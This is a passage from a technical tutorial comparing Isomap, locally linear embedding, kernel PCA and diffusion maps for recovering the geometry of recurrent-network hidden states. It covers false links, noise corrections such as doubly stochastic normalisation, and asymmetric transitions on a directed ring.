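Four states, A, B, C and D, spaced a quarter-turn apart, show why the distances do not fit in flat space. A and C are 6 apart, and B is 3 from each, so B must lie halfway between them. D must lie at the same point for the same reason, but B and D should be 6 apart.

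Isomap keeps the two coordinates with eigenvalue 44.8, which place the states on a circle of radius 2.73. Neighbouring states are 1.41 apart in this embedding, compared with a path length of 1, and opposite states are 5.46 apart, compared with 6. Adding the next positive pair, k = 3, brings opposite states to 5.82 but pushes neighbours out to 2. Tenenbaum and colleagues measure the misfit by the residual variance, 1 − R², where R is the correlation between path lengths and distances in the embedding. For the ring it is 0.05 with two coordinates and 0.07 with four. A researcher who chooses the number of coordinates at which the misfit stops falling would therefore choose two, although the ring's intrinsic dimension is one. The two-coordinate embedding still has the states in the right order, and it is the same flat circle that the diffusion map approaches after ten hops.

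### One false link

Suppose the twelve states instead lie along a line attractor that bends into a C, with its two ends one step apart across the gap. If Isomap links only neighbours along the attractor, B has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 143, and the embedding is a straight line. If it also links the two ends, 15 of the 66 path lengths shorten, the longest from 11 to 1. The graph is then the same as the ring's, so Isomap returns a circle, and a researcher might wrongly report a ring attractor.

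Isomap is prone to false links between hidden states because trajectories from different trials can pass close to each other while representing different things. Two trajectories are joined if even one saved state on each lies within the linking radius of the other. In *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002) showed that a small amount of noise can cause this problem. They added noise to the 1,000-point Swiss roll from the original Isomap paper and kept the linking radius of 5 that had worked on clean data. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 per cent of the data's smallest extent folded the embedding over on itself. They argued that choosing a safe radius requires knowing the manifold's shape in advance, which Isomap users do not.

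In a reply published with the critique, Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford wrote that a slightly smaller radius, between 4.3 and 4.6, unrolls the same noisy data correctly. They choose the radius by plotting how it affects the residual variance and the share of points that drop out because no path connects them to the rest. On the noisy roll, the residual variance was 0.25 at a radius of 5 and at most 0.01 between 3.5 and 4.6. With the radius chosen this way, Isomap tolerated noise of up to about 12 per cent of the gap between the roll's layers with 1,000 points, and 20 per cent with 2,000.

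The reply answers the objection for a Swiss roll, whose residual variance can fall close to zero. A ring's residual variance never gets that low, so a moderate value for hidden states might come from a false link in the neighbor graph or from a real loop. A sudden jump in residual variance as the neighborhood radius grows is better evidence of a false link than the value at any one radius.

Algorithms that remove suspicious links face a similar difficulty. One of them, CycleCut (Gashler and Martinez, 2012), never splits the graph and under common conditions removes every short-circuiting link. But in the C-shaped example, the false link produces the same graph as a true ring, so no method that uses only the links can tell the two apart. The researcher needs other evidence, such as the order of observations in time, which Tenenbaum and colleagues suggest using to help choose neighbours. A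 trained network can also be run for more trials, and if no trajectory crosses the gap, the loop is suspect.

Diffusion distance is less vulnerable to false links because it averages over many paths. Suppose each state on a surface has 20 true neighbours, all linked with equal weight, and one false link joins two distant regions. A walker at either end of the false link has a 1 in 21 chance of taking it on each hop, and a walker anywhere else must first reach one of those two states. In Isomap, every shortest path between the two regions can run through the link. A Gaussian kernel also gives a long link less weight than a short one, whereas Isomap either includes a link or leaves it out. The advantage disappears when the false link is as strong as the true ones and there are few other paths. On the twelve-state C, a diffusion map with equal link weights would also return a ring.

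### Locally linear embedding keeps local recipes

Roweis and Saul (2000), in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Locally Linear Embedding*, avoid long distances altogether. LLE first writes each hidden state as a weighted sum of its K nearest neighbours, choosing the weights w_ij that minimise

Σ_i ‖h_i − Σ_j w_ij h_j‖², with Σ_j w_ij = 1 for every i

Locally linear embedding gives zero weight to states outside a state's neighbourhood. Rotating, shifting or rescaling a state together with its neighbours leaves the weights unchanged, so they describe the arrangement of a small patch regardless of where it sits in state space. If the manifold is nearly flat at that scale, the same weights should also work for coordinates on the manifold.

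The second stage holds the weights fixed and looks for new coordinates y_i that minimise

Σ_i ‖y_i − Σ_j w_ij y_j‖²

Putting every state at the same point would make this sum zero, so LLE also requires the coordinates to be uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. The coordinates are the eigenvectors of M = (I − W)ᵀ(I − W) with the smallest eigenvalues, excluding the constant eigenvector. Here W is the matrix of LLE weights, not the network's recurrent connections.

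On the twelve-state ring with two neighbours per state, each neighbour has a weight of ½ by symmetry. The eigenvalues of M are (1 − cos 30k°)², which gives 0.018, 0.25 and 1 for k = 1, 2 and 3. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue, 0.018, has eigenvectors cos θ and sin θ, so LLE returns the same circle as Isomap, apart from its size.

LLE does not preserve distances, even locally. It gives every coordinate a variance of one, so a strip eight times as long as it is wide would come out square even if LLE otherwise recovered it perfectly. LLE therefore cannot show which of two task variables moves the hidden state further.

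The choice of K causes more trouble. K weights that sum to one can fit positions only within a flat patch of K − 1 dimensions, so K must exceed the intrinsic dimension. If K is much larger, though, many sets of weights fit equally well. Take five states at positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a straight line, and reconstruct the middle one from the other four. Weights of ½ on either the inner pair or the outer pair reconstruct it exactly, so small disturbances determine which solution LLE finds. Roweis and Saul add a small penalty on large weights, which in this example gives all four states a weight of ¼. The strength of the penalty can also affect the result. A large neighbourhood may also reach across a fold. In their reply to Balasubramanian and Schwartz, Tenenbaum and colleagues mention that LLE made substantial errors on the noisy Swiss roll with a linking radius of 5.5, which had worked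 on the clean one.

Uneven sampling makes it hard to choose a single K. The nearest K states cover a small region where the network state moves slowly and a large one where it moves quickly. In the earlier example, the state moves 0.1 units per step and neighbouring trials run 1 unit apart, so about 20 states from the same trial lie closer than any state from another trial. With K = 12, the number Roweis and Saul used for photographs of a face, every neighbour would come from the same trial, except near the trial's ends. The weights would then describe motion along a trajectory but not the surface across trials.

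If no links join the trials, M has a zero eigenvalue for each trial, and LLE's leading coordinates can only label the trials. The problem is easier to notice with Isomap, because the path lengths between trials are infinite. Roweis and Saul advise analysing disconnected pieces separately, but for hidden states, thinning each trajectory or running more trials usually makes more sense.

### Kernel PCA needs a similarity chosen in advance

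*Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (Schölkopf, Smola and Müller, 1998) starts from a map Φ that sends each hidden state to a longer list of features, such as all products of two units' activities. A straight direction among the features can correspond to a curved coordinate in state space, so PCA on the features can find curved structure. The list can be very long. Fadanni and colleagues' networks have 256 recurrent units, so products of five activities give about 10 billion features.

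PCA needs only the inner products of the feature lists, and a suitable kernel computes these directly as k(i, j) = Φ(h_i) · Φ(h_j), without writing out the features. The researcher computes the N × N matrix K of kernel values, centres it as K_c = H K H, and finds the eigenvectors v_l and eigenvalues λ_l of K_c. The coordinates are √λ_l v_l(i), as in Isomap. Kernel PCA can return more components than there are units, up to N.

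Its weakness is that the researcher chooses the kernel before seeing the manifold. Suppose that a network's heading states form a flat circle of radius 1 around the origin, and take the kernel (h_i · h_j)². For headings θ and θ′ this equals

cos²(θ − θ′) = ½ + ½ cos 2(θ − θ′)

When the kernel is the squared inner product, centring removes the constant and leaves only the coordinates cos 2θ and sin 2θ. These form a perfect circle on which opposite headings share the same point. Cubing the inner product instead would keep opposite headings apart, with cos θ and sin θ as the leading coordinates.

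A Gaussian kernel has a different limitation. The squared distance between two states' feature lists, 2 − 2k(i, j), levels off as the states move apart. The feature lists are 1.40 apart for states separated by two bandwidths and 1.41 apart for states separated by twenty. Beyond a short range, kernel PCA therefore cannot distinguish a state that is moderately far away from one on the other side of the manifold. Widening the bandwidth does not solve this, because kernel PCA with a very wide Gaussian kernel reduces to ordinary PCA. A diffusion map can start from the same kernel without this limitation, because its random walk connects distant states through a series of short-range similarities. In *Statistical Embedding*, a survey of these methods, Tjøstheim, Jullum and Løland (2021) describe the general problem of choosing the best kernel as unsolved.

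Schölkopf and colleagues also warn that a point in feature space may not correspond to any input. A researcher who wants to set a network to a chosen position in the embedding would need a second model to map that position back to a hidden state.

### The same last step with different kernels

The final eigenvector calculations look alike for a reason. Ham, Lee and colleagues (2003), in *A kernel view of the dimensionality reduction of manifolds*, showed that Isomap and LLE amount to kernel PCA with a kernel built from the data. For Isomap the kernel matrix is

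K = −½ H S H

and for LLE it is

K = λ_max I − (I − W)ᵀ(I − W)

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of M. Subtracting M reverses the order of the eigenvalues, so the smallest ones that LLE uses become the largest. Bengio, Delalleau and colleagues (2004), in *Learning Eigenfunctions Links Spectral Embedding and Kernel PCA*, give the matching form for Laplacian eigenmaps, a close relative of diffusion maps. In the notation used for diffusion maps it is

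K(i, j) = k_α(i, j) / √(d(i) d(j))

This is the matrix A from the proof about diffusion distance, so its eigenvectors give the diffusion map's coordinates after rescaling.

The correspondence between Isomap and kernel PCA is inexact because kernel PCA requires a matrix without negative eigenvalues, and Isomap's matrix often has some, such as the −12 in the ring example. Ham and colleagues point out that these negative eigenvalues vanish as the amount of data grows without limit, if the manifold's geodesic distances match distances in a flat space.

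In all three matrices, the similarity between two hidden states also depends on the other states in the sample. For example, Isomap's entry for two states can change when a new trial adds states that create a shorter path between them, whereas a Gaussian kernel's value depends only on the two states themselves.

This dependence makes it less obvious how to place new states, and the original versions of Isomap and LLE gave coordinates only for the sample. Bengio and colleagues extended both with the Nyström formula. For Isomap, the formula uses the shortest paths from the new state to the sampled ones. For LLE, a limiting case of the formula finds the weights that best reconstruct the new state from its nearest neighbours, then applies them to those neighbours' coordinates. Bengio and colleagues tested the extensions on the 698 face images by leaving out one image at a time and comparing its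 predicted position with its position when included. In most cases the error was no larger than the shift caused by replacing about 2 per cent of the images. They tested only new samples from the same manifold, not disturbed states. LLE's weights sum to one however far away a state is, so a researcher should check how well they reconstruct the state before trusting its position.

Isomap and LLE often start from the same list of neighbours, so a false link can distort both results. If both show a loop, their agreement is weaker evidence that the loop is real than it appears.

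### Choosing among the methods

Direct comparisons don't show that any one method is best overall. Tjøstheim and colleagues applied Isomap, LLE and kernel PCA to three noisy curves nested inside one another. All three methods separated the curves when the noise had a standard deviation of ½. At a standard deviation of 2, only kernel PCA came close to separating them, and LLE collapsed the innermost curve almost to two points. This was a single simulated example, and separating curves is easier than recovering position along them.

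Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear methods on recordings from the hippocampus, motor cortex and prefrontal cortex. The two types of method often gave similar results. When the behaviour was more complex, nonlinear methods tended to find fewer dimensions than linear ones, though their coordinates may be harder to interpret. PCA is the better choice if it shows the same structure, since each of its coordinates is a weighted sum of unit activities.

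| Method | What it preserves | What the researcher chooses | What commonly breaks it | Placing new states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomap | Shortest-path distances, as far as flat space allows | K or linking radius; number of coordinates | A single false link; loops and holes distort distances | Shortest paths to sampled states, then the Nyström formula |
| LLE | Weights that rebuild each state from its neighbours | K; penalty on large weights; number of coordinates | Neighbourhoods that are too small, too large or confined to one trial | Weights on the nearest sampled states |
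| Kernel PCA | Variance among the features defined by the kernel | Kernel and its settings; number of coordinates | A kernel that merges distant states or ignores long-range structure | Built into the method |
| Diffusion map | Diffusion distance, averaged over many paths | Bandwidth, α and number of steps; which coordinates to keep | Gaps in sampling; a bandwidth wider than the gap between folds; repeated coordinates | Nyström formula |

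## What noise does to the recovered geometry

Isomap, locally linear embedding, diffusion maps and kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel all start from distances between saved hidden states. Noise distorts those distances, and in a network with hundreds of units, small errors in each unit add up to a large error in the distance.

### Noise in the dynamics and noise in the measurement

Many trained networks include noise ξ(t) in the update rule:

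h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t) + b) + ξ(t)

Dynamical noise disturbs the network's state h(t), and because the network computes each new state from the disturbed one, the noise alters the rest of the trial. Measurement noise η(t) affects only the saved copy, h(t) + η(t), while the network continues from h(t). The saved states of an artificial network contain no measurement noise beyond rounding error, but recordings of brain activity contain both kinds of noise.

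The effect of dynamical noise depends on its direction. Suppose that near a line attractor, each step keeps 80 per cent of any displacement away from the line and all of any displacement along it. If the noise has variance σ² per step in each direction, the variance away from the line settles at σ²/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8σ², while the variance along the line keeps growing and reaches 100σ² after 100 steps. A good embedding would leave out the displacement away from the line, which only thickens the cloud of states. Removing the displacement along the line would misrepresent what happened in the trial, because that displacement changes the value the network has stored.

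The thickness affects distances much as measurement noise does, except that it persists from one step to the next. In this example, 80 per cent of a state's displacement away from the line carries over to the next step, so the noise inflates the squared distance between consecutive states only a fifth as much as it does between states from different trials. A state's nearest neighbours are therefore even more likely to all come from its own trial.

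### Small errors in many units

Let m be the number of units, and suppose that every saved state has independent noise with mean zero and variance s² in each unit. The squared distance between two different noisy states is

‖h_i + η_i − h_j − η_j‖² = ‖h_i − h_j‖² + ‖η_i‖² + ‖η_j‖² + r_ij

where r_ij = 2(h_i − h_j)·(η_i − η_j) − 2η_i·η_j. The cross term r_ij averages zero, and each squared noise length averages ms². Squared distances therefore rise by about 2ms², which is 1.28 for 256 units and s = 0.05.

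On a ring of radius 1, the true squared distance is 4 between opposite states and 0.27 between states 30 degrees apart. The noise raises these to 5.28 and 1.55, so their ratio falls from 15 to 3.4.

The increase in squared distance varies from pair to pair, so it can change which states are nearest, whereas a constant increase would not. For nearby states, the standard deviation of the increase is about 2s²√(2m), or 0.11. This equals the true squared distance between states 19 degrees apart on the ring, so the noise largely scrambles the order of neighbours within that range.

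Even a constant increase harms Isomap, which adds up link lengths. Ten links of true length 0.1 should total 1, but noise lengthens each to about 1.14, for a total of 11.4. A single link of true length 1 grows only to 1.5. Path length then depends mostly on the number of links, so the shortest path is the one with the fewest links, even if it cuts across a fold.

In locally linear embedding, the noise in a neighbour j adds a term ‖η_j‖² w_ij² to the error that the weights are chosen to minimise. This term acts like the penalty on large weights that Roweis and Saul add deliberately, but the researcher does not control its strength, which here is about 0.64 per neighbour. If the neighbours lie within 0.1 of the state, their true squared distances are at most 0.01, so the penalty dominates and pushes all the weights towards 1/K. The weights then depend little on how the neighbours are arranged.

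### Why equal noise nearly cancels in a diffusion map

A Gaussian kernel turns the added noise terms into factors. If r_ij is small enough to ignore, the noisy similarity between two different states is

k̃(i, j) = a_i k(i, j) a_j, with a_i = exp(−‖η_i‖²/ε)

When the noise is equally strong everywhere, the similarities between different states all shrink by the same factor, but each state's similarity to itself remains 1. With ε = 0.1 in the 256-unit example, the factor is e^(−12.8), or about 0.000003. If a state's clean similarities to all the other states add up to 50, the noisy ones add up to about 0.00014, so the random walker almost never leaves that state.

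The remedy is to set each state's similarity to itself to zero. The common factor then appears in every entry of a row and in the row's sum, so dividing each entry by the sum cancels it. The cancellation is only approximate because the increase in squared distance varies between pairs. A deviation of 0.11 changes a similarity by a factor of about 3 at ε = 0.1, but by only 12 per cent at ε = 1.

Noise that varies between states does not cancel, because dividing by the row sum removes a_i, the factor for the state the walker is leaving, but not a_j, the factor for its destination. If two destinations are at the same true distance, but one has s = 0.05 and the other has s = 0.025, then at ε = 0.1 the walker is about 120 times as likely to hop to the quieter one. Quiet states can therefore become hubs that appear close to many states that are far away on the manifold (Li, Kluger and Landa, 2025,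 *Recovering the Euclidean Geometry of High-Dimensional Data Under Heterogeneous Noise*).

Noise in hidden states is likely to be uneven. If noise enters before a hyperbolic tangent, a unit with activity near 0 passes on nearly all of it, while a unit at 0.9 passes on only about 19 per cent. In recordings of neurons, the variance of spike counts tends to rise with firing rate.

The density correction in a diffusion map can make the problem worse. Suppose the noise varies slowly across the manifold, so that neighbours share roughly the same factor a. The weight that the walk gives to a region where the states have density ρ is then proportional to

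a^(1 − 2α) ρ^(1 − α)

The random walker drifts toward regions with little noise when α = 0 and toward noisy regions when α = 1, which would otherwise be the natural choice for hidden states. The noise factor cancels at α = 1/2, but only if neighbouring states are about equally noisy.

### Doubly stochastic normalisation

Landa, Coifman and Kluger (2021), in *Doubly-Stochastic Normalization of the Gaussian Kernel is Robust to Heteroskedastic Noise*, remove the noise factors without having to estimate them. ("Heteroskedastic" means that the variance differs between data points.) They set the diagonal of the kernel matrix to zero and look for one positive number c_i per state such that the matrix

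B(i, j) = c_i k̃(i, j) c_j

has rows that each sum to one. Since B is symmetric, its columns sum to one as well, which makes it doubly stochastic.

To see why this removes the noise, suppose that the numbers c_i balance the clean kernel k. The numbers c_i/a_i then balance the noisy one, because

(c_i/a_i) · a_i k(i, j) a_j · (c_j/a_j) = c_i k(i, j) c_j

With more than two states and a zero diagonal, only one set of positive numbers balances a given kernel. Balancing the noisy kernel must therefore give c_i/a_i and recover the clean matrix. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm finds these numbers by repeatedly replacing each one with 1/Σ_j k̃(i, j) c_j. Each round takes time proportional to the square of the number of states.

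The argument omits r_ij, and the theorem of Landa and colleagues gives conditions under which this is safe. The theorem assumes that the clean states have length at most 1, and that the number of states and the bandwidth stay fixed as the number of dimensions m grows. The noise must have mean zero and be independent between states, with a variance of at most C/m in any direction, for a constant C. The difference between the noisy and clean doubly stochastic matrices then shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/2), so four times as many dimensions halve the error. The total noise in a state can be larger than the state itself, even though the variance in each direction must be small.

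A wide network with a fixed amount of noise per unit can also meet these conditions. If the additional units carry task signals like those of the existing ones, dividing every state by √m brings the data into the theorem's setting. The limit on variance in any one direction is harder to meet, because recurrent connections can concentrate noise from many units in a few directions. Drift along a line attractor is an extreme case. The normalisation correctly leaves that drift in place, because the stored value has changed.

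In their first simulation, Landa and colleagues placed 1,000 points on a circle in 10 to 10,000 dimensions and added noise of widely varying strength. Between 100 and 10,000 dimensions, the squared error of the doubly stochastic matrix fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/m, as the theorem predicts. With ordinary row normalisation, the error levelled off.

A second simulation used 500 dimensions and noise that varied smoothly around the circle, with a maximum size between 0.01 and 1. The leading eigenvectors of the doubly stochastic matrix were close to sines and cosines, and the embedding was an evenly filled circle. The row-normalised eigenvectors jumped at the two noisiest places, and a researcher might have mistaken these jumps for breaks in the ring.

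The method also helped on real gene-expression measurements from two types of blood cell, where a cell's nearest neighbour was of the wrong type about a twentieth as often as with row normalisation.

### Finite samples and outliers

The 2021 theorem does not cover what happens as a researcher saves more states or narrows the bandwidth. Landa and Cheng (2022), in *Robust Inference of Manifold Density and Geometry by Doubly Stochastic Scaling*, bound the error for N states on a smooth, closed manifold. At a fixed bandwidth, the relative error in each entry of B is at most a constant times the largest of

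E √(log m), E² √(m log m) and √(log N / N)

where E measures the noise in its strongest direction. If E is about 0.05, these terms are roughly 0.12, 0.09 and 0.08 for 256 units and 1,000 states. Saving more states would lower only the last of them, which is already the smallest.

Landa and Cheng also show that the balancing numbers contain useful information. For a manifold of dimension d,

c_i ≈ exp(‖η_i‖²/ε) / √((N − 1)(πε)^(d/2) ρ(i))

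so a large c_i can mean either a noisy state or a sparsely visited region. To separate the two, they estimate the density ρ(i) from B itself, for example as 1/((N − 1) Σ_j B(i, j)²), up to a constant. Dividing out the density leaves an estimate of each state's noise, which they subtract from the squared distances. They tested this on a circle in 1,000 dimensions. Among each point's 50 nearest neighbours, more than 80 per cent were correct with the corrected distances and fewer than 60 per cent with the noisy ones.

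The density estimate matters for diffusion maps because the doubly stochastic matrix on its own corresponds to α = 1/2. Landa and Cheng use the estimate to construct noise-resistant versions for every α from 0 to 1. At α = 1, their version was about as accurate as the usual one on clean data and more accurate on noisy data when the bandwidth was small. Their density estimates stayed accurate even when the bandwidth was much smaller than the noise, which relaxes Coifman and Lafon's rule that the bandwidth should exceed the displacement caused by noise.

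Cheng and Landa (2022), in *Bi-stochastically normalized graph Laplacian*, study outliers, where noise corrupts some points and leaves the rest clean. They prove that this Laplacian still approximates the right differential operator. Up to logarithmic factors, the outliers add an error of r_max ε^(−3/2), where r_max is the largest cross term |r_ij| and ε is the bandwidth. Halving ε makes this error 2.8 times as large.

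The proof covers the operator but not its eigenvectors, which Cheng and Landa tested by simulation. They placed 1,000 points on a circle in 2,000 dimensions. The probability that a point was corrupted varied around the circle and reached 95 per cent in places. The mean squared error of the first two nonconstant eigenvectors was 0.127 for an ordinary diffusion map with α = 1/2 and 0.004 for the doubly stochastic version. The α = 1/2 correction fails here because clean and corrupted points are mixed in the same neighbourhoods. When the noise followed the same distribution everywhere, the errors were much closer, at 0.009 and 0.003 respectively.

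### Subtracting the noise from the distances

Li and colleagues write that doubly stochastic normalisation becomes slow and unstable at small bandwidths, usually needs tuning, and performs poorly when the density is uneven. Their alternative corrects the distances before a kernel is chosen, so it also works with Isomap.

The method assigns every state a partner so that each state serves as a partner exactly once and the total squared distance is as small as possible. Every state's noise then enters the total exactly twice, whatever the assignment. The noise therefore has almost no influence on the choice, and the best assignment pairs states that are truly close. A second round finds each state another partner. If j and l are the two partners of state i, their true distances are nearly zero, and the noise in state i is about

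‖η_i‖² ≈ ½ (D_ij + D_il − D_jl)

where D is the noisy squared distance. For 1,000 points on a circle in 10,000 dimensions, the correction more than tripled the share of correctly identified neighbours for K up to 40. In another test, noise made two separate circles appear connected, and the corrected distances separated them again.

If we apply this to hidden states, a state's best partner will often be the next state in the same trial. Dynamical noise carries over from one step to the next, so the distance between the two understates the noise. Excluding nearby steps as partners would avoid this problem, provided that other trials pass close enough. The classical algorithm for the assignment also takes time proportional to N³, so 50,000 states would require heavy computation.

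Noise limits what any correction can recover. Ding and Wu (2020), in *Impact of signal-to-noise ratio and bandwidth on graph Laplacian spectrum*, find that when the total noise exceeds the signal, the noisy kernel carries little information about the clean one. This need not conflict with the results for doubly stochastic normalisation, which allow noise larger than the signal, because the bandwidths differ. Ding and Wu use a bandwidth at least as large as the noise. The kernel is then nearly linear over the range of the signal, and a diffusion map has little advantage over PCA.

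### PCA before embedding

*Mathematics of Data Science* describes PCA followed by diffusion maps as a popular way to handle noisy data. Keeping 10 of 256 dimensions reduces the noise in squared distances from 1.28 to about 0.05, if the discarded dimensions contain only noise.

If they contain some signal, PCA can change the shape of the manifold. Consider a network whose states follow the closed curve

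(cos θ, sin 2θ, 0.2 sin θ)

The third direction accounts for only 2 per cent of the variance, so PCA with a 95 per cent threshold removes it. The remaining curve is a figure of eight, in which θ = 90° and θ = 270° share a point. These two states are 0.4 apart in the network's activity, but no method applied after PCA could distinguish them.

Hu, Ding and Kang (2026), in *Adaptive Sparsity-Aware Projection-Assisted Spectral Embedding*, use the data to choose how many directions to keep. They express each point in a fixed set of directions, estimate the noise variance from the weakest ones, and keep those with at least 1.5 times that variance. These directions are wavelets, which suit signals with local features, such as images. Hidden units have no natural order, so there is less reason to expect a few wavelets to capture their activity.

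The same threshold would not work for principal components, because PCA selects the directions in which the noise happens to be largest. With 1,000 independent states and 256 units, the leading component of pure noise has about 2.3 times the true noise variance.

### Smoothing and time-delay vectors

Replacing each state with the average over five consecutive steps cuts independent measurement noise from 1.28 to about 0.26. But averaging also pulls curved trajectories inwards. On a limit cycle that takes 20 steps, a five-step average shrinks the circle to 90 per cent of its radius, a ten-step average to 64 per cent, and a 20-step average to a single point.

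Smoothing can also create states that the network never visited. If a network jumps from one fixed point to another in a single step, a five-step average puts four evenly spaced states between them. Over many trials, these states connect the two fixed points and could be mistaken for part of a line attractor.

A time-delay vector joins several consecutive states into one longer vector:

H(t) = (h(t), h(t−1), …, h(t−L+1))

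If two trajectories stay equally far apart for L steps, their squared distance over all L steps is L times its single-step value, and so is the average contribution of the noise. The random variation in that contribution grows only by a factor of √L if the noise is independent from step to step. With L = 5, the variation relative to the true squared distance falls by a factor of 2.2, which makes neighbours easier to rank.

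However, delay vectors separate identical hidden states with different histories. Suppose the heading network reaches the same state after a left turn and after a right turn. Given the same inputs, it will behave identically from then on, but the delay vectors differ, so the ring gains an extra dimension for recent turning. Delay vectors also understate recent changes, because two trajectories that separated only at the last step differ in just one of the L parts.

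Delays are more useful for brain recordings than for trained networks whose full hidden state is available. Brain recordings cover only some of the neurons in a circuit, so past activity can stand in for variables that can't be read from those neurons at a single moment.

### Longer diffusion times

Taking more steps of the random walk shrinks the coordinates with small eigenvalues, which are often the noisiest but may also contain a real variable. On a strip eight times as long as it is wide, the coordinate for width decays 64 times as fast as the one for length. When the length coordinate has shrunk to 90 per cent of its original size, the width coordinate is down to about 0.1 per cent, and the strip looks like a line.

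Running the random walk for more steps cannot correct a false link, because the eigenvectors stay the same. The walk also has more chances to cross the link, which brings the two regions it joins closer together relative to the rest of the map.

### Averaging over trials

Averaging 20 trials with identical inputs reduces the measurement noise in squared distances from 1.28 to 0.064. Averaging works well if the underlying trajectories are the same in every trial, but dynamical noise makes them different. If the stored angle on a ring attractor has drifted with a standard deviation of 60 degrees across trials, the average state lies at only 58 per cent of the ring's radius. If half the trials end at one fixed point and half at another, the average lies midway between them, in a state the network may never reach. Sudden jumps at different times in different trials average to a gradual ramp,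 which looks like accumulation of evidence.

For a trained network, the researcher can avoid averaging by switching off the dynamical noise, although the trials then need varied inputs to cover the manifold. The researcher can also run each noisy state forward for a few steps without noise, under constant input. In the line-attractor example, ten steps reduce the displacement from the line to 11 per cent and leave the stored value unchanged. If the network only approximates a line attractor, the run has to be short, because the states would otherwise drift to a few fixed points and the line would disappear from the embedding.

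## Asymmetric distances and the direction of time

The embedding methods described so far assume that hidden state A is as close to B as B is to A. Euclidean distance has this property, but the neighbour lists and kernels that researchers build from it often don't. A network's transitions may also go from A to B but never back. Most methods average the two directions. Averaging does little harm if the asymmetry is an accident of sampling, but it can erase the difference between a network that stores an angle and one that keeps time.

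### Where asymmetry comes from

If four states lie at positions 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a line and a fifth lies at 1, the fifth state's two nearest neighbours are those at 0.2 and 0.3, but the fifth is not among the two nearest neighbours of either. The same asymmetry occurs in a trained network when a few states from a fast movement lie near a region where the network lingers.

A researcher can link two states if either is among the other's nearest neighbours, or only if both are. *Optimal construction of k-nearest neighbor graphs for identifying noisy clusters* (2009) finds the stricter rule better for identifying the single most distinct cluster, but finds no substantial difference between the rules for identifying many at once. *HDLouvain* (2026), which clusters peptide measurements, keeps one-way links because dropping them would break up small, tight clusters. For hidden states, the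 stricter rule would cut off the fifth state and could break a trajectory at its fastest point. The looser rule keeps long links, which may act as shortcuts in Isomap.

Uneven noise also produces one-way links, because noisy states often have low-noise hubs among their nearest neighbors, but the hubs rarely have noisy states among theirs. *High-Dimensional Clustering via Nearest-Neighbor Asymmetry* (2023) points out that small differences in scale have large effects in high dimensions. For example, if many states with 256 units share one true position, but half have noise of 0.05 per unit and half have 0.06, the nearest neighbors of both groups are mostly the states with less noise.

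Bandwidths that differ between points have a similar effect. t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods for drawing high-dimensional data in the plane, give each point its own bandwidth, usually narrower where points are dense. With the kernel exp(−distance²/2σ²), two states 1 unit apart with bandwidths of 0.5 and 1 have a similarity of 0.14 measured from the first state and 0.61 from the second. t-SNE averages the two values, which gives 0.37 before rescaling, while UMAP's rule, p + q − pq, would give 0.66. Dagès, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Data Asymmetry*, call these ways of removing the asymmetry poorly justified. They derive a symmetric alternative that uses the harmonic mean of the two bandwidths, which gives 0.32 here, but they prefer to keep the asymmetry because it carries information about sampling density. That argument is weaker for a trained network, where the density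 depends partly on how long the experimenter makes each part of a trial.

Asymmetry in the dynamics is a property of the network itself. If the network often goes from state A to state B in one step but never from B to A, a matrix of transition counts will show this asymmetry. Asymmetric diffusion map modelling, which the loop-finding method LOOPER relies on, and MIND, a method for hippocampal recordings, both start from such one-step transitions.

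### Why diffusion maps need symmetry

The transition matrix P of an ordinary diffusion map is not symmetric either, because dividing by row sums affects crowded and isolated states differently. But its random walk is reversible, meaning it has the two-way balance that the proof about diffusion distances requires. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) proves that a walk is reversible exactly when it comes from a symmetric kernel. Without reversibility, as Seabrook and Wiskott (2022) explain in *A Tutorial on the Spectral Theory of Markov Chains*, the eigenvalues can be complex and there may be fewer eigenvectors than states. The eigenvectors also may not be perpendicular, and then the squared differences between coordinates no longer add up to the squared diffusion distance.

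A map built from the eigenvectors of P can fail to separate the stages of a trial, even one with only three stages. Suppose the network starts in stage A, moves to B and then to C with probability ½ per step, and stays in C. The rows of P are (½, ½, 0), (0, ½, ½) and (0, 0, 1), and the eigenvalues are 1, ½ and ½. The repeated eigenvalue has only one eigenvector, (1, 0, 0), so the map puts B and C at the same point. Seabrook and Wiskott describe an alternative, the real Schur decomposition, which always gives as many real, perpendicular vectors as there are states. It would separate B from C, but the vectors depend on the order in which the researcher takes the eigenvalues.

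A preferred direction doesn't always break reversibility. Seabrook and Wiskott give the example of a walker on a line of 100 states that steps right with probability 0.52 and left with probability 0.48. The walk is reversible because a walker that crosses from state 40 to state 41 must cross back before it can make the same crossing again. The preference makes the walker spend about 2,800 times as long at the right-hand end as at the left. A symmetric kernel can therefore represent steady drift along a line attractor, but not net circulation around a loop.

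### A ring with a direction

Suppose a researcher divides the hidden states on a ring into twelve equal groups and counts the network's transitions among them. From any group, the state stays with probability 0.5, moves one group forward with probability 0.4 and moves one back with probability 0.1. A random walker that follows these probabilities imitates the network's movement, unlike the walker in an ordinary diffusion map.

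The waves e^(ikθ) = cos kθ + i sin kθ are eigenvectors of this matrix, with eigenvalues

λ_k = 0.5 + 0.4 e^(2πik/12) + 0.1 e^(−2πik/12) = ½ + ½ cos(2πk/12) + 0.3 i sin(2πk/12)

For k = 1 this is 0.933 + 0.15i. Multiplying a complex number by it rotates the number by 9.1 degrees, so a full lap takes about 39 steps. The mean drift of 0.3 groups per step implies 40, and the difference would shrink with finer groups. Each multiplication also scales the number's magnitude by 0.945, which leaves about 10 per cent of it after a lap. The magnitude shrinks because walkers that start together spread out, and after 40 steps their positions have a standard deviation of about four groups.

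Averaging the matrix with its transpose changes the forward and backward probabilities to 0.25 each, which gives the undirected ring from the earlier example. A ring attractor whose stored angle jitters equally in both directions has this matrix even before averaging. A clock that runs the other way, or one that never steps back, also has this matrix after averaging. We therefore can't tell from the averaged matrix whether a ring stores an angle or keeps time.

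Skipping the averaging does not fully solve the problem. The formula for diffusion distance still works on the directed ring, and for opposite states after one step it gives

D_1² = 12 × 2 × (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01) = 10.08

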